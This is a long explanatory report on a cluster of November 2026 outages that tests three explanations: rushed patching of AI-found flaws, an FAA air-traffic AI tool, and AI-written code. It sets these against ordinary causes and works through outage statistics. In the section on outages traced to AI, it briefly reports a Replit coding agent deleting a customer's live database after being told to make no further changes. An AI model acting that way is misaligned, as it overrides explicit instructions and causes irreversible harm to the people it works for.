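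### Microsoft's record October update

Most organisations deal with AI-found flaws by installing updates from their software suppliers. Microsoft releases its main batch of fixes on the second Tuesday of each month. The batch of October 13, 2026, fixed 1,413 flaws, according to *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day* (Kovacs, 2026). That was roughly eight times as many as the October 2025 batch, which fixed about 170.

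The surge was under way before October. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs, 2026) reported that September's batch of nearly 1,000 flaws was about ten times the normal size. By mid-October, Microsoft had fixed more than 4,000 flaws that year, compared with 1,261 in all of 2020, its previous record year. The company credited large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, with finding so many of them. This is the best public evidence that AI has increased the patch load.

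Other suppliers have also sped up their patching. In May, Anthropic reported that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the number of published flaws across the industry rose by 45% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026.

The number of installations has grown much less than the number of fixes, because Microsoft normally combines a month's security fixes for a version of Windows into one package. Huculak (2026), in *Microsoft just broke its October Patch Tuesday record again*, counted 1,102 Windows fixes among the 1,413, and an engineer can install hundreds of them with a single restart. However, each package now changes more code.

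The timing fits the patching claim only loosely. Microsoft's October batch of patches came out 30 days before its outage, and the next batch was due on November 10, two days before the outage. Large organisations could well have been installing either batch in mid-November. But Microsoft releases a batch every four or five weeks, so an outage on almost any date would come fairly soon after a release.

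### How soon attackers use a flaw

Attackers also use AI, though the public evidence for this is thinner than the evidence about defenders. Sandra Joyce, who runs Google's threat intelligence group, told a House hearing in June that a group of criminals had used an AI model to find an unknown flaw and write an attack for it (Joyce 2026, *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*). The criminals had planned to use the attack on a large scale, but Google helped the supplier release a patch first. It was the only confirmed case Google had seen, but Joyce expected there were others. She also said attackers were using AI to exploit newly disclosed flaws before organisations could install the patches.

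Security companies measure the time available in different ways. Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, estimated that attackers in 2025 began using a flaw an average of seven days before its patch came out (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gave earlier figures from the same series. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* used a government list of flaws known to be under attack. The table compares their results with Garrity's.

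| Source | What it measured | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Average time from patch to first attack | 63 days (2018); −1 day (2024) | −7 days (2025) |
| Garrity | Median time from publication to known attack | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| Rapid7 | Median time to appear on the government's list | 8.5 days | 5 days |

The estimates of the usual delay, minus seven days and 80 days, differ because the companies track different flaws, and because a few attacks that begin long before a patch lower an average much more than a median. All three companies found that the delay had shortened. Much of the change came before Mythos, however, and Kutscher wrote that Mandiant did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

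Garrity also found that attackers began using about 200 flaws within a month of publication in the first half of 2026, close to the figures for 2024 and 2025, even though many more flaws had become public. The chance that attackers would quickly use any one new flaw had therefore fallen, which is another reason for caution.

A negative average also limits what faster patching can achieve. If attackers are using a flaw a week before its patch exists, faster patching can't protect the first victims, though it can still protect organisations that the attackers haven't reached.

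### Official deadlines of three days

In June 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal civilian agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days, according to The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities*. Agencies must consider whether a flaw is exposed to the internet, whether attackers already use it, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026) reported that CISA said it was responding to AI services that could help attackers find and exploit flaws.

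Organisations usually take much longer than three days to fix a flaw. CISA officials quoted by CyberScoop cited Verizon's research on flaws already under attack, which found that organisations completely fixed only 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a complete fix rose to 43 days. An organisation that usually takes that long would have to work about 14 times as fast to meet the deadline.

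The directive explains little about the November outages. It doesn't apply to private companies or to the NSA's classified systems, and the agencies it covers had until December 7 to adopt the new timetable. It does apply to the FAA, but the ground stop began with an equipment installation. The directive is more useful as evidence of what officials considered urgent, though the October warning about PHP was even more urgent.

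### Less testing and more changes at once

A team that can properly test ten fixes a day would finish a batch of 170 in 17 working days, before the next monthly batch arrived. A batch of 1,400 would take 140 working days, or more than six months, and several more batches would arrive during that time. Real teams test packages instead of single fixes, so they are not this far behind. But if the work grows faster than the staff, a team has to hire people, leave flaws unpatched for longer or test less.

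Bank of America hired people, while others seem to have tested less, although the evidence for this is mostly general commentary. Krebs reported warnings from security experts that Microsoft's huge batches of updates were straining the teams that test them. Jeff Collins, who runs the technology company WanAware, told Forlini that AI finds flaws "at machine speed" while testing remains "stuck at human speed".

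Anthropic advised organisations in May to "shorten their patch testing and deployment timelines". It also recommended protections that don't depend on any one patch, such as requiring a second proof of identity at sign-in. A team can shorten testing without making it worse, for example by automating manual checks, but a team without the money or skills to do that may skip some checks instead. None of the organisations whose systems failed in November has published figures on how much testing it did before and after the surge.

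The time of year may have added to the pressure. Many banks, shops and airlines avoid non-urgent changes from around Thanksgiving until the new year, because an outage during the holidays would be especially costly. Their engineers try to finish work in the weeks beforehand. In 2026 those weeks came soon after Microsoft's two largest updates. Patches and upgrades could therefore have fallen in the same maintenance windows, though no organisation has said that this happened.

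Old systems make each change riskier. Nitin Raina, the chief information security officer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, told American Banker in April that banks combine old core systems with modern interfaces, and that the old equipment "can be difficult to patch quickly". He thought banks already had this problem but needed to deal with it faster because of Mythos.

### A worked example

Installing more patches could increase the risk of an outage. This example assumes that each fix has a 0.1% chance of causing an outage at an organisation that installs it, and that the fixes fail independently of each other. The chance that 170 fixes all cause no outage is then 0.999 to the 170th power, or about 84%, which leaves a 16% chance of at least one outage. With 1,400 fixes, the chance of at least one outage is about 75%.

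The 0.1% rate is an assumption, not a measurement. The table shows how much the answer depends on it.

| Assumed chance of an outage per fix | 170 fixes | 1,400 fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.7% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 16% | 75% |
| 1% | 82% | More than 99.9% |

Bundling also complicates the calculation. If the 0.1% risk came from each installation and not from each fix, an organisation that installed 20 packages would have only a 2% chance of an outage, whether they contained 170 fixes or 1,400. The risk probably depends on both the number of installations and the number of fixes, because a restart carries some risk however small the package is, and a package that changes more code has more ways to go wrong.

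Shorter testing would raise the share of fixes that cause an outage. Suppose 1% of fixes would cause an outage without any testing, and testing catches nine out of ten of these, leaving the 0.1% in the example. If hurried testing catches only eight out of ten, the rate doubles to 0.2%, and the chance of at least one outage from 1,400 fixes rises from 75% to 94%.

Fixes can also interfere with each other. One might slow a program by making it check each request more carefully, while another makes a second program give up sooner on slow replies. Each works alone, but together they cause errors. Testing fixes one at a time would miss all such conflicts. An eightfold increase in fixes, from 170 to 1,400, raises the number of possible pairs about 68-fold, from 14,365 to 979,300. If one pair in a million caused an outage, the risk of at least one such outage would rise from 1.4% to 62%. The real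 increase is probably smaller because most pairs affect programs that never communicate.

The example probably overstates the risk from each fix. If the 75% figure were realistic, about three quarters of the organisations that installed all of October's fixes would have had an outage from that batch alone. Seven well-known failures in a week, several of them with other likely causes, are far fewer than that rate would produce. Many small outages never make the news, and few organisations use every Microsoft product, but the true chance of a serious outage per fix is still probably well below 0.1%. The example is better evidence that risk grows with the number of patches than of how large the risk was in November.

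### How often fixes go wrong

Faulty fixes are fairly common, but most don't cause an outage. For a 2011 paper, *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Zuoning Yin and colleagues sampled bug fixes from four large operating systems and found that about 15% to 24% were wrong in a way that affected users. For a 2017 paper, Frank Li and Vern Paxson studied several thousand security fixes in open-source software and found that about 5% harmed the software in some way and about 7% did not fully fix the flaw.

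These rates are far higher than 0.1%, but the researchers counted a different kind of failure. A fix that breaks a rarely used feature for a few customers counts as faulty, even if it never stops a bank's website. Both studies are also older than the current wave of AI-found flaws, so they can't show whether hurried patches now fail more often than they used to. Answering that would require many organisations' records of which changes they made, how long they tested them and what broke afterwards.

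### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

A hurried security change can cause enormous damage even when it isn't a response to a flaw found by AI. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running its Falcon software, which watches for signs of an attack. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. The failure grounded flights, delayed hospital appointments and disrupted banks around the world.

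The update was a small file that Falcon used to recognise a new method of attack. The software expected 21 pieces of information, but the program that supplied them provided only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing one, it read a part of the computer's memory that it should not have accessed. Falcon runs deep inside Windows, so the error crashed the whole computer. Many computers crashed again each time they restarted.

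A bug in CrowdStrike's automatic checker let the faulty file through. Similar files had worked since the spring, which gave the company false confidence. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that didn't repair machines that had already crashed. Staff had to restart many of them in a special mode and delete the file by hand. Delta Air Lines took days to recover and cancelled about 7,000 flights.

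CrowdStrike's most important mistake was sending the file to all customers at once. It tried out new versions of its main program in stages, but not files of this kind, because they were meant to protect against new attacks quickly. Even customers who had chosen to receive new versions of the program late got the file immediately. A staged rollout would probably have limited the damage to a small number of machines.

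The failure makes the patching claim more believable, because it shows that a security change that puts speed first can stop airlines and banks. But the file was not a patch for a vulnerability and no AI-found flaw prompted it, so this kind of accident can happen in any year.

The systems of CrowdStrike's customers failed within minutes of each other because they had all received the same file. The November 2026 outages, by contrast, began on different days in unrelated systems, and engineers didn't trace them to a shared product. If patches caused several of them, the organisations most likely made separate mistakes under similar pressure.

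### Flaws that can wait

Most flaws don't need an emergency fix. CISA studied one large agency and found that only 1% of its flaws fell under the three-day deadline, while 60% could wait until the next system upgrade, CyberScoop reported. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Krebs that 26 Microsoft flaws had appeared on CISA's list of flaws under attack in 2026. That is less than 1% of the number Microsoft had fixed by mid-October.

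AI-found flaws don't seem more dangerous than others. Garrity checked 1,061 of them against evidence of real attacks and found that attackers had used 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws. AI models can also overestimate how serious a flaw is. Anthropic reported in May that reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws Mythos had rated as serious and confirmed that rating for only 62%. An organisation that rushed to install every fix would be taking a risk for little benefit.

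It is hard to tell which fixes are urgent, because nobody can be sure in advance which flaws attackers will choose, and evidence of an attack often emerges months later. And if one urgent Windows fix comes in the same package as hundreds that could wait, an engineer can't install it alone and has to rush or delay them all.

Even if every fix came separately, sorting them by urgency would only partly reduce the risk of an outage. In the worked example, if staff rushed only the most urgent 1%, or 14 fixes, and tested the other 1,386 normally, the chance of at least one outage would be about 76%, compared with 94% if they rushed everything. Sorting would remove most of the extra risk from rushing, but not the risk that comes from installing so many fixes.

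### AI as a tester of patches

AI might also relieve the bottleneck it has created. Joyce described a Google tool called CodeMender that can automatically write, check and apply patches. In the first three weeks of a service called Claude Security, customers used an Anthropic model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Both companies have an interest in promoting such tools because they sell them, but there is no obvious reason why AI should be good at finding flaws and not at fixing them. An AI system can also run thousands of tests overnight, which would help a team with more patches than its staff can test.

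Testing how a patch behaves in a particular organisation is harder. Amit Shah, the head of the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that AI "may not know what else breaks when you fix it". A bank's old payments system may depend on undocumented behaviour, and an AI system that has seen only the patched program can't test for that. An AI tester limited to the machines that Microsoft's engineers used could easily have missed the gateway defect too.

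If AI makes testing faster, managers may install patches sooner and cut the time people spend checking them. The benefit depends on whether managers use the time saved to improve the tests or just to shorten deadlines.

### The risk of waiting

Rushing a patch may still have been the right decision even if an outage followed. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compared patching to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is disruptive but much better than letting the bridge collapse. He told Forlini that he expected the number of flaws to peak and then fall as companies fixed the underlying problems in their software.

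The comparison works best when a flaw is easy to reach and attackers are already using it. A bank that fixes such a flaw in a day and breaks its log-ins for an afternoon may have made a sensible choice, because a thief who gets in can steal money or customers' records, and the bank can't undo that by reversing a patch. Rapid7 counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws that attackers had used in 2025, up from 71 in 2024.

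## Claims that an FAA AI tool or AI-written code was to blame

According to the patching claim, people broke systems while fixing flaws that AI models had found. Two other explanations that circulated in November blamed AI more directly. One was that a new AI tool at the FAA had caused the ground stop. The other was that companies had replaced experienced programmers with code written by language models, and that this code was now failing.

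### What SMART does

SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) is an air traffic planning tool. It combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict where the airspace will become too crowded. The startup Air Space Intelligence designed the $875 million system.

A team near Washington studies SMART's output and sends recommendations to the FAA's command centre, which relays them to controllers, so the tool doesn't direct planes itself (Ortutay and Funk, 2026, *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system*). For example, the FAA normally closes off bad weather in large rectangular blocks, although storms often have gaps that planes could fly through. SMART can show where those gaps are likely to be, and a person decides whether to use them.

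The FAA began using SMART over Washington on September 21, according to Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026). In that trial, it helped reroute 180 flights and saved them an average of ten minutes each. The agency extended it to the airspace of all 22 en route centres on November 10, three days before the network failed.

### How the suspicion spread

On the day of the ground stop, several outlets pointed out that it came soon after the FAA expanded its AI tool, SMART. O'Neill (2026), in the New York Post's *FAA launched new AI ‘SMART’ tool*, credited The Washington Times with the details of the expansion. TMZ's *FAA Rolled Out New A.I. Traffic Tool Days Before Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) described the timing as "raising some eyebrows". While the ground stop was still in force, Tangermann (2026), in *Entire US Airspace Shut Down*, asked in his headline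 whether the timing was a coincidence. He wrote that any connection was unclear, but that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin had told a reporter who asked about SMART, "We're looking at that."

Coleman (2026), in *The AI Went Live Tuesday*, complained that Mullin had reported zero evidence of a rogue AI and then, when asked about SMART, said "you can't rule out anything at this point". Together the two statements sounded evasive, though each was reasonable a few hours into an investigation.

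Air Space Intelligence denied that afternoon that SMART or any of its other products had caused the ground stop. At the evening briefing, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said there was "no possible way" SMART could have affected what happened. He said this was because SMART only makes recommendations and has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the systems that controllers use to track planes (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*).

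House Democrats had already asked Congress's audit office in October to examine SMART. They worried that it could invent safety information or interfere with controllers' judgement, and that controllers had received little training. These are serious concerns, but they are about bad advice, which could send too many planes down one route but could not make radar and radio links drop out at 17 centres.

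By November 18, Tangermann was reporting the patching claim instead. He wrote that suspicions about AI "appear to be warranted" and did not mention SMART.

### What the router findings leave open

Duffy's explanation had a gap. The failure was in FTI, the network that carries radar data and radio traffic between facilities, not in STARS or ERAM, and he did not address whether SMART uses FTI. SMART needs live flight information, and some of it may well travel over FTI. The company's denial mentioned its "integration with FAA and ATC" (air traffic control), so SMART has at least some link to the agency's systems.

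The later findings make that link much less important because they point to equipment in Arkansas and Texas and to a router setting. The trouble at the Arkansas site had also begun by October 21, when the technician's first attempt to install the router failed and SMART was in use only around Washington.

SMART could still have added some traffic to old routers that were near their limit. Nobody involved in the investigation has publicly suggested this, although L3Harris would have had an obvious reason to mention another supplier's new product. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Mullin floated superintelligence. The FAA is blaming the hardware*, reports that Delta Air Lines chief executive Ed Bastian blamed faulty equipment and human error and said there was no evidence of an AI trigger. Bastian was not an investigator, but the ground stop had hurt his airline, and it had little reason to protect the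 FAA's software.

The theory could become plausible again if the network's traffic log for November 13 showed unusual traffic to or from SMART's computers before the flood began, or if tests showed old routers failing only when SMART's data feeds were running. L3Harris, which runs the network, should have the log, but neither it nor the FAA has published it. Without such evidence, the theory rests on the three-day gap. That gap is weak evidence because the FAA was changing so much equipment that autumn that a failure on almost any date would have come a few days after some upgrade.

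### Who blamed AI-written code

AI critic Gary Marcus raised the second explanation on the day Microsoft's email came back. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026), a post mostly about AI companies' finances, he wrote that nobody would be surprised if AI-written code turned out to be behind the outage. He gave no evidence that it was. Four days later, in *Wake up! America's infrastructure is melting*, he argued that AI appeared partly responsible for a longer list of failures, but noted that one of them, at the railway company Amtrak, had turned out to be a separate issue.

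Tim Allen, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, made a broader version of the claim in *Yes, all these tech outages are absolutely related* (Allen, 2026), which named Microsoft, the FAA, Chase, Wells Fargo, Amtrak, Apple and the NSA. He argued that hype about AI had led executives to make bad decisions, led officials to weaken the country's security and left programmers out of practice. He did not think that one faulty program had caused all the outages. According to the article's subheading, executives were "slashing staff" and relying on language models to write code. Allen included himself among the programmers and admitted to approving code that he should have reviewed more thoroughly.

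The list is a weakness, because Wells Fargo never confirmed an outage and the FAA's trouble began with a router installation.

Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, believed that people had designed, written and tested all the failed systems in the old way. He found this more worrying than if AI had been to blame. If careful human review had missed these faults, he feared what would happen as AI produced more code than people could read.

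Woodruff also assumed more than outsiders knew. Microsoft's faulty fix dates from July 2026, when AI coding tools were already common. More than a year earlier, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had estimated that software wrote 20% to 30% of the code in some of the company's projects. Breck-McKye (2026) pointed out in *Software is breaking down at a systemic level* that companies like Microsoft don't disclose whether AI helped build the systems that break.

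It was therefore reasonable to ask about AI-written code, but people had been too quick to blame it before. In April, *Uptime golf* (2026) described how users of the social network Bluesky had blamed its outages on "vibe coding", or letting a language model write software with little checking. One outage came from an ordinary mistake and another from an extended attack.

### The loss of experienced staff

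Allen's argument combines the loss of experienced engineers with heavy use of AI to write code, but a company can have either problem without the other.

Microsoft cut about 15,000 jobs in 2025, including programming jobs. But the company has not disclosed whether the team responsible for the failed gateway lost anyone, or whether AI took over any of its work. Breck-McKye quoted Axel Rischin, a former Microsoft engineer, who wrote in March that the company had rushed its Azure cloud platform to market and then covered its weaknesses with quick fixes. Azure went on sale in 2010, so if Rischin is right, some of its problems long predate AI-written code. He was criticizing Azure in general, not the gateway.

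Loss of expertise is best documented at the FAA, where far fewer employees reportedly now take part in jobs like the one in El Dorado. But there is no sign that AI replaced them, and the contractor's technician was experienced.

Some experimental evidence supports Allen's worry about skills. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. The experiment measured what people learned in a short session, so it is weak evidence about engineers with decades of experience.

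Losing those engineers might matter more once a system has failed. IBTimes UK's *Senior Engineer Cites Reported 15-Hour Microsoft Outage* (2026) described a Reddit post whose author argued that AI is still limited at diagnosing failures across many connected systems. Other users disagreed about how long this limitation would last. If the author is right, replacing veterans would make outages longer, but not necessarily more common. Microsoft's slow repair is weak evidence for this, because a months-old defect on servers that kept failing would have slowed an experienced team too.

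### How reliable AI-written code is

The recent evidence most favourable to AI-written code comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

This is good evidence against the idea that AI-written code is generally much worse, but the total number of mistakes can still grow if firms make more changes. A firm that reverses 2% of its changes would reverse 40 instead of 20 if it went from 1,000 changes to 2,000. Reversals are also an incomplete measure, because they include only the mistakes that someone notices and undoes. Microsoft's July fix would have counted as a success for more than three months. One firm's results also may not apply to companies with weaker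 testing or older systems.

Earlier studies were less favourable. Google's DORA research group surveyed nearly 5,000 technology workers for its 2025 report, *State of AI-assisted Software Development*. Respondents who used AI more reported faster software delivery, but also more changes that failed or needed urgent repair. A survey can't show that AI caused these problems, since teams under pressure to work faster may both use more AI and make more mistakes.

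CodeRabbit, a company that sells automated code review, compared 470 proposed changes to open-source software in 2025 and found about 1.7 times as many problems in those written with AI. Many of the problems would never cause an outage, and the company benefits when customers worry about AI-written code. Both studies also predate the current models. Together with He and colleagues' results, they suggest that the outcome depends heavily on how well a company tests and reviews its code.

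### Outages traced to AI

Companies have traced a few failures to AI, though not always to code it wrote. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database after the customer told it to make no further changes. Replit's chief executive apologised. The cause was clear because the agent's commands were on record, but the agent did the damage by operating the system directly rather than through code it had written.

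AI agents can also overload a service that people built. Orosz (2026) reported in *The Pulse* in March that availability at GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, had fallen to around 90%, or about three days of downtime a month. This was partly because GitHub couldn't handle the extra traffic from AI coding agents.

Amazon came under similar suspicion that month after a run of failures on its shopping site. An executive had admitted to staff that the site's availability "has not been good recently". Amazon told Fortune that only one of the incidents discussed at an internal meeting was related to AI and that none involved AI-written code (report reposted by paserbyp, 2026). Amazon sells AI coding tools, so it had a reason to play down their role, but it had checked its incidents and answered the question directly, which most of the organisations with outages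 in November have not done.

### Records of who wrote the code

A company can often find out whether AI wrote a faulty line. Programmers keep their code in a system that logs each change, who submitted it and usually who approved it. Orosz noted that Claude Code and GitHub Copilot automatically list themselves as contributors. A missing label is only weak evidence that a person wrote the code, because a programmer can remove the label or paste in code from a chatbot.

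To confirm the claim for one of the November outages, a company would need a record of this kind for the lines of code that failed. Confirming Allen's fuller argument would also require evidence that the company had lost people who would probably have caught the mistake. The table lists what the public knows about the origin of each failure.

| Organisation | Reported source of the failure | Public evidence about AI-written code |
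|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | A software fix from July 2026 | The final report denies that "AI tooling" caused the change |
| FAA | A router setting, a faulty line and old Cisco routers | None; the old routers date from 2001 to 2006 |
| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug, reportedly in a release from the same day | None |
| United Airlines | A "technology issue" | None |
| NSA | Systems that failed to restart after PHP patches | None |
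| Apple | An internal update | None |
| Marriott | A "technical issue" | None |

Microsoft's denial is the only direct evidence about any of them, and it counts against the claim. Outsiders can't check the denial because the company has not published the code or its history. But Microsoft would be taking a considerable risk by making a false statement in a formal report to customers, since many of its own engineers could expose it.

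The claim is least settled at JPMorgan and Apple, because both blamed software and neither has said how the faulty code was produced. If the FBI official was right that a release on that Monday caused JPMorgan's outage, its case should be easier to settle, because the bank would have only one release to search and should be able to tell from its logs who submitted each change.

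## The case that AI had little or nothing to do with it

Many of the engineers and security specialists who commented thought the outages could be explained without AI. They argued that each failure had an ordinary cause, that neglected systems break down anyway, and that people were noticing small failures because two large ones had made them nervous. Stanciuc included a line that expresses this view, "Complex systems fail in boring ways", in the summary of her article, but didn't name the speaker there. The line is also consistent with the patching claim, since a server failing to restart after a patch is a boring failure too.

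### Ordinary causes

Liz Fong-Jones, who works at the software-monitoring company Honeycomb, said that "there's very little that these incidents have in common" (Walker, 2026, *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*). She called them cascading failures, a decades-old problem, and compared them to a broken traffic light that backs up one junction and then the streets around it.

Her description fits Microsoft and the FAA well, but nobody outside United, Apple or Marriott knows whether failures cascaded there. Even where a failure did cascade, something else had to start it. When she added that the outages had nothing to do with "shipping code with AI", she was rejecting the theory that AI-written code caused them, not the claim that rushed patches did.

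Chris Krebs, who ran CISA during the first Trump administration (not the journalist Krebs who reported on Microsoft's updates), told CBS that the events looked connected but "all the available evidence suggests that they're not", according to The Washington Post. He spoke on Tuesday morning, when the public knew almost nothing about the failures at the NSA, Apple and Marriott.

Walker wrote that most of the outages had been attributed to software patching. But the same article listed causes for Chase, United, the FAA and Microsoft, and none of them was explicitly a patch. Hochstein reviewed the coverage a day later and found explicit reports of vulnerability patching only for the NSA. He also found an explanation for the failure at Workday, which most lists leave out, and it doesn't involve a security flaw. Services at the company's disaster recovery site, which is supposed to take over in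 an emergency, had unexpectedly written to its live databases and left the data inconsistent.

In August, three months before the outages, *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software* (Hochstein, 2026) described similar failures. It sorted most major incidents into three areas: systems that run out of capacity, networks that send traffic the wrong way, and security controls that lock out legitimate users. It added that some risky changes, such as moving to new equipment, are unavoidable, and that systems built to improve reliability can themselves cause outages. In November, Microsoft's servers ran out of capacity, and its automatic rerouting made the problem worse. The FAA's contractor was moving to new equipment, and Workday's trouble came from its backup site.

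He can't have tailored these categories to the November outages. But the categories are broad, and a rushed security patch could set off a failure in any of them, so the match shows only that the outages were of familiar kinds.

### Neglected systems

In *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?*, cybersecurity journalist Zack Whittaker (2026) blamed decades of technical debt, meaning shortcuts and postponed maintenance that make a system harder to run later. He wrote that the teams who maintain old systems lack money and have lost experienced people. He did give AI some role, because he thought some of those people had been passed over for "AI slop".

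Old systems failed before AI models were finding flaws in large numbers. According to Goldin's *FAA Outage*, the damaged file behind the January 2023 ground stop had also affected the backup system. The 90-minute halt led to more than 1,300 cancellations and 9,000 delays.

Companies may neglect their systems because reliability costs money now and pays off later, if at all. *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness*, an essay on the website of the security technologist Bruce Schneier, compares modern software to a house that would collapse if any one of its suppliers failed. It argues that some failures are "just random", the result of a dependency nobody foresaw. The economist Michel Santi (2026), in *United States*, took a similar view of the ground stop. His essay, "The outage with no culprit", called the router replacement a routine operation of a kind carried out thousands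 of times a year.

David Woods, an emeritus professor of systems engineering at Ohio State University, put more of the blame on management. He told Walker that organisations were "cutting out the tests" and other safeguards to make complex systems run faster and cheaper. That would support the claim that companies rushed, but their motive would be to cut costs rather than fear of hackers.

Neglect explains why a system is fragile better than why it failed on a particular day. The FAA's Cisco routers were already old in October, so anyone who blames age alone still has to treat the November timing as a coincidence.

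### Attention after two large failures

Whittaker said he didn't know whether there were more outages than usual. He wrote that a large outage leaves everyone on edge, and then "any minor outage can quickly spiral into another big news event". He published this at 9:31 a.m. Eastern on November 17, about 15 minutes after complaints about Marriott began, and Marriott's sign-in problem was national news by that afternoon.

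His best evidence is a Microsoft 365 outage in September that lasted longer than November's but got much less mainstream coverage. The comparison isn't perfect, because a longer outage can still affect fewer people.

Worried people also check for problems, which probably added to the complaints. On the morning of the Chase outage, Karoline Leavitt, a former White House press secretary, said on Fox News that she was checking her bank account "with a little bit of worry".

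Once a list of failures exists, writers also add to it. Grantham-Philips and colleagues opened their overview with the outages and a cyberattack on an unclassified CIA system, which was a different kind of event. But not every story about a small outage was prompted by that week's anxiety. International Business Times' *Omni Fiber Down?* (2026) reported a regional internet provider's third outage in four days, but the same outlet had published *Spectrum Down?* (2026), a similar report about another provider, more than a week before Microsoft's outage.

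Heightened attention can't explain why the Microsoft outage and the ground stop are on the list, because those two events created the attention. At most, it explains why some of the smaller failures, such as Marriott's, are there.

### The odds of seven outages in a week

Suppose outages of this size happen independently, at a steady average rate of r a week. The chance of exactly k outages in a given week is then e^(−r) × r^k / k!, where e is about 2.718 and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. This is called a Poisson distribution. Adding the chances for seven, eight, nine and so on gives the chance of a week with at least as many outages as November's.

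| Average outages a week | Seven or more in one given week | In at least one of 52 separate weeks | In any seven-day stretch of a year (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008% | 0.4% | 2% |
| 1.17 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.45% | 21% | 59% |
| 3 | 3.4% | 83% | 99% |

People noticed the week of November 12 because it was bad, so it is fairer to ask how often such a week turns up in a year than how likely it was in that particular week. The last column is fairer still, because the run started on a Thursday and a reporter would have noticed seven failures in any seven days. If the week is judged as though someone had chosen it beforehand, coincidence looks almost impossible at a rate of one outage a week. That makes any common cause look better supported than it is, whether it is patching, hackers or AI-written code.

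The average rate matters even more. Going from one outage a week to two raises the chance over 52 separate weeks about fiftyfold, and changing what counts as an outage can easily double the rate.

The count for the week itself is just as flexible. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*, counted four major systems in six days, Kerravala (2026), in *Six days, six outages*, counted six, and Nandlall (2026), in *Eight outages in six days*, counted eight. Hochstein counted nine. If outages average one a week, the chance that at least one of the separate weeks in a year has four or more is 63%, but the chance that one has nine or more is only about 0.006%. Anyone who counts smaller failures to reach nine also has to count them in ordinary weeks, which raises the average.

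### What the outage trackers recorded

Outages are extremely common under some definitions. Cockroach Labs' *2025 top outages* reported that 55% of surveyed organisations had an outage at least weekly and that organisations averaged 86 hours of downtime a year. The company sells a database designed to keep running through failures, so it benefits from alarming figures. If the 500 largest US companies matched its survey, at least 275 would have an outage every week. United's 100 minutes would be about 2% of an average organisation's yearly downtime.

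Downdetector's figures come closer to measuring what the public would call a major outage. Luke Kehoe, an analyst at Ookla, which runs the site, told Walker that Downdetector had received nearly 6 million US problem reports in the seven days to November 16, the most in any week for a year. *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026) gave 6.4 million for a week, perhaps covering slightly different days.

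These totals show that the week was unusually disruptive, but they count complaints rather than outages, and one very large outage can produce most of the complaints. For the Microsoft outage alone, at least 1,000 reports came from each of more than 90 countries and territories (Kehoe, 2026, *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure*).

However, Kehoe's figures show only three major outages in the previous 30 days, compared with a typical five. Downdetector's research chief told Gioino that the cluster was "a bit of a coincidence".

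Five major outages in 30 days is about 1.17 a week, the second row of the table. The press's count of seven shouldn't be compared with that rate, because Downdetector's threshold evidently excludes some of the seven and its users can't report a failure on NSANet. By Downdetector's count, there were at most three major outages in the week to November 16. At the typical rate, a given week has an 11% chance of three or more, so a year would have about six such weeks on average.

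The count of three major outages in 30 days is also evidence against the patching claim. Microsoft released its two largest batches of fixes in September and October, so organisations should have been installing them during those 30 days. If the extra patches had doubled the usual rate of major outages from five to ten in 30 days, the chance of seeing three or fewer would have been about 1%, compared with 27% at the usual rate. The period seems to have ended before Tuesday's failures, but even if Apple's is added as a fourth, the chance of seeing so few at the doubled rate is only 3%.

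That is fairly good evidence against a large general rise in big consumer outages. It can't rule out a smaller rise, or a rise in failures that customers don't see. The "typical" figure may also include months when the patch load was already heavy.

### Shared pressure behind separate causes

The calculation assumes that outages are independent, but real ones probably bunch together. Suppose half of all weeks are calm, with an average of one outage, and half are busy, with an average of three. The overall average is still two, but the chance of seven or more in a random week is 1.7%, nearly four times what it would be if every week had an average of two. A surge of security patches could make a week busy, but a rush to finish upgrades before the holidays could too, so bunching alone doesn't show what caused it.

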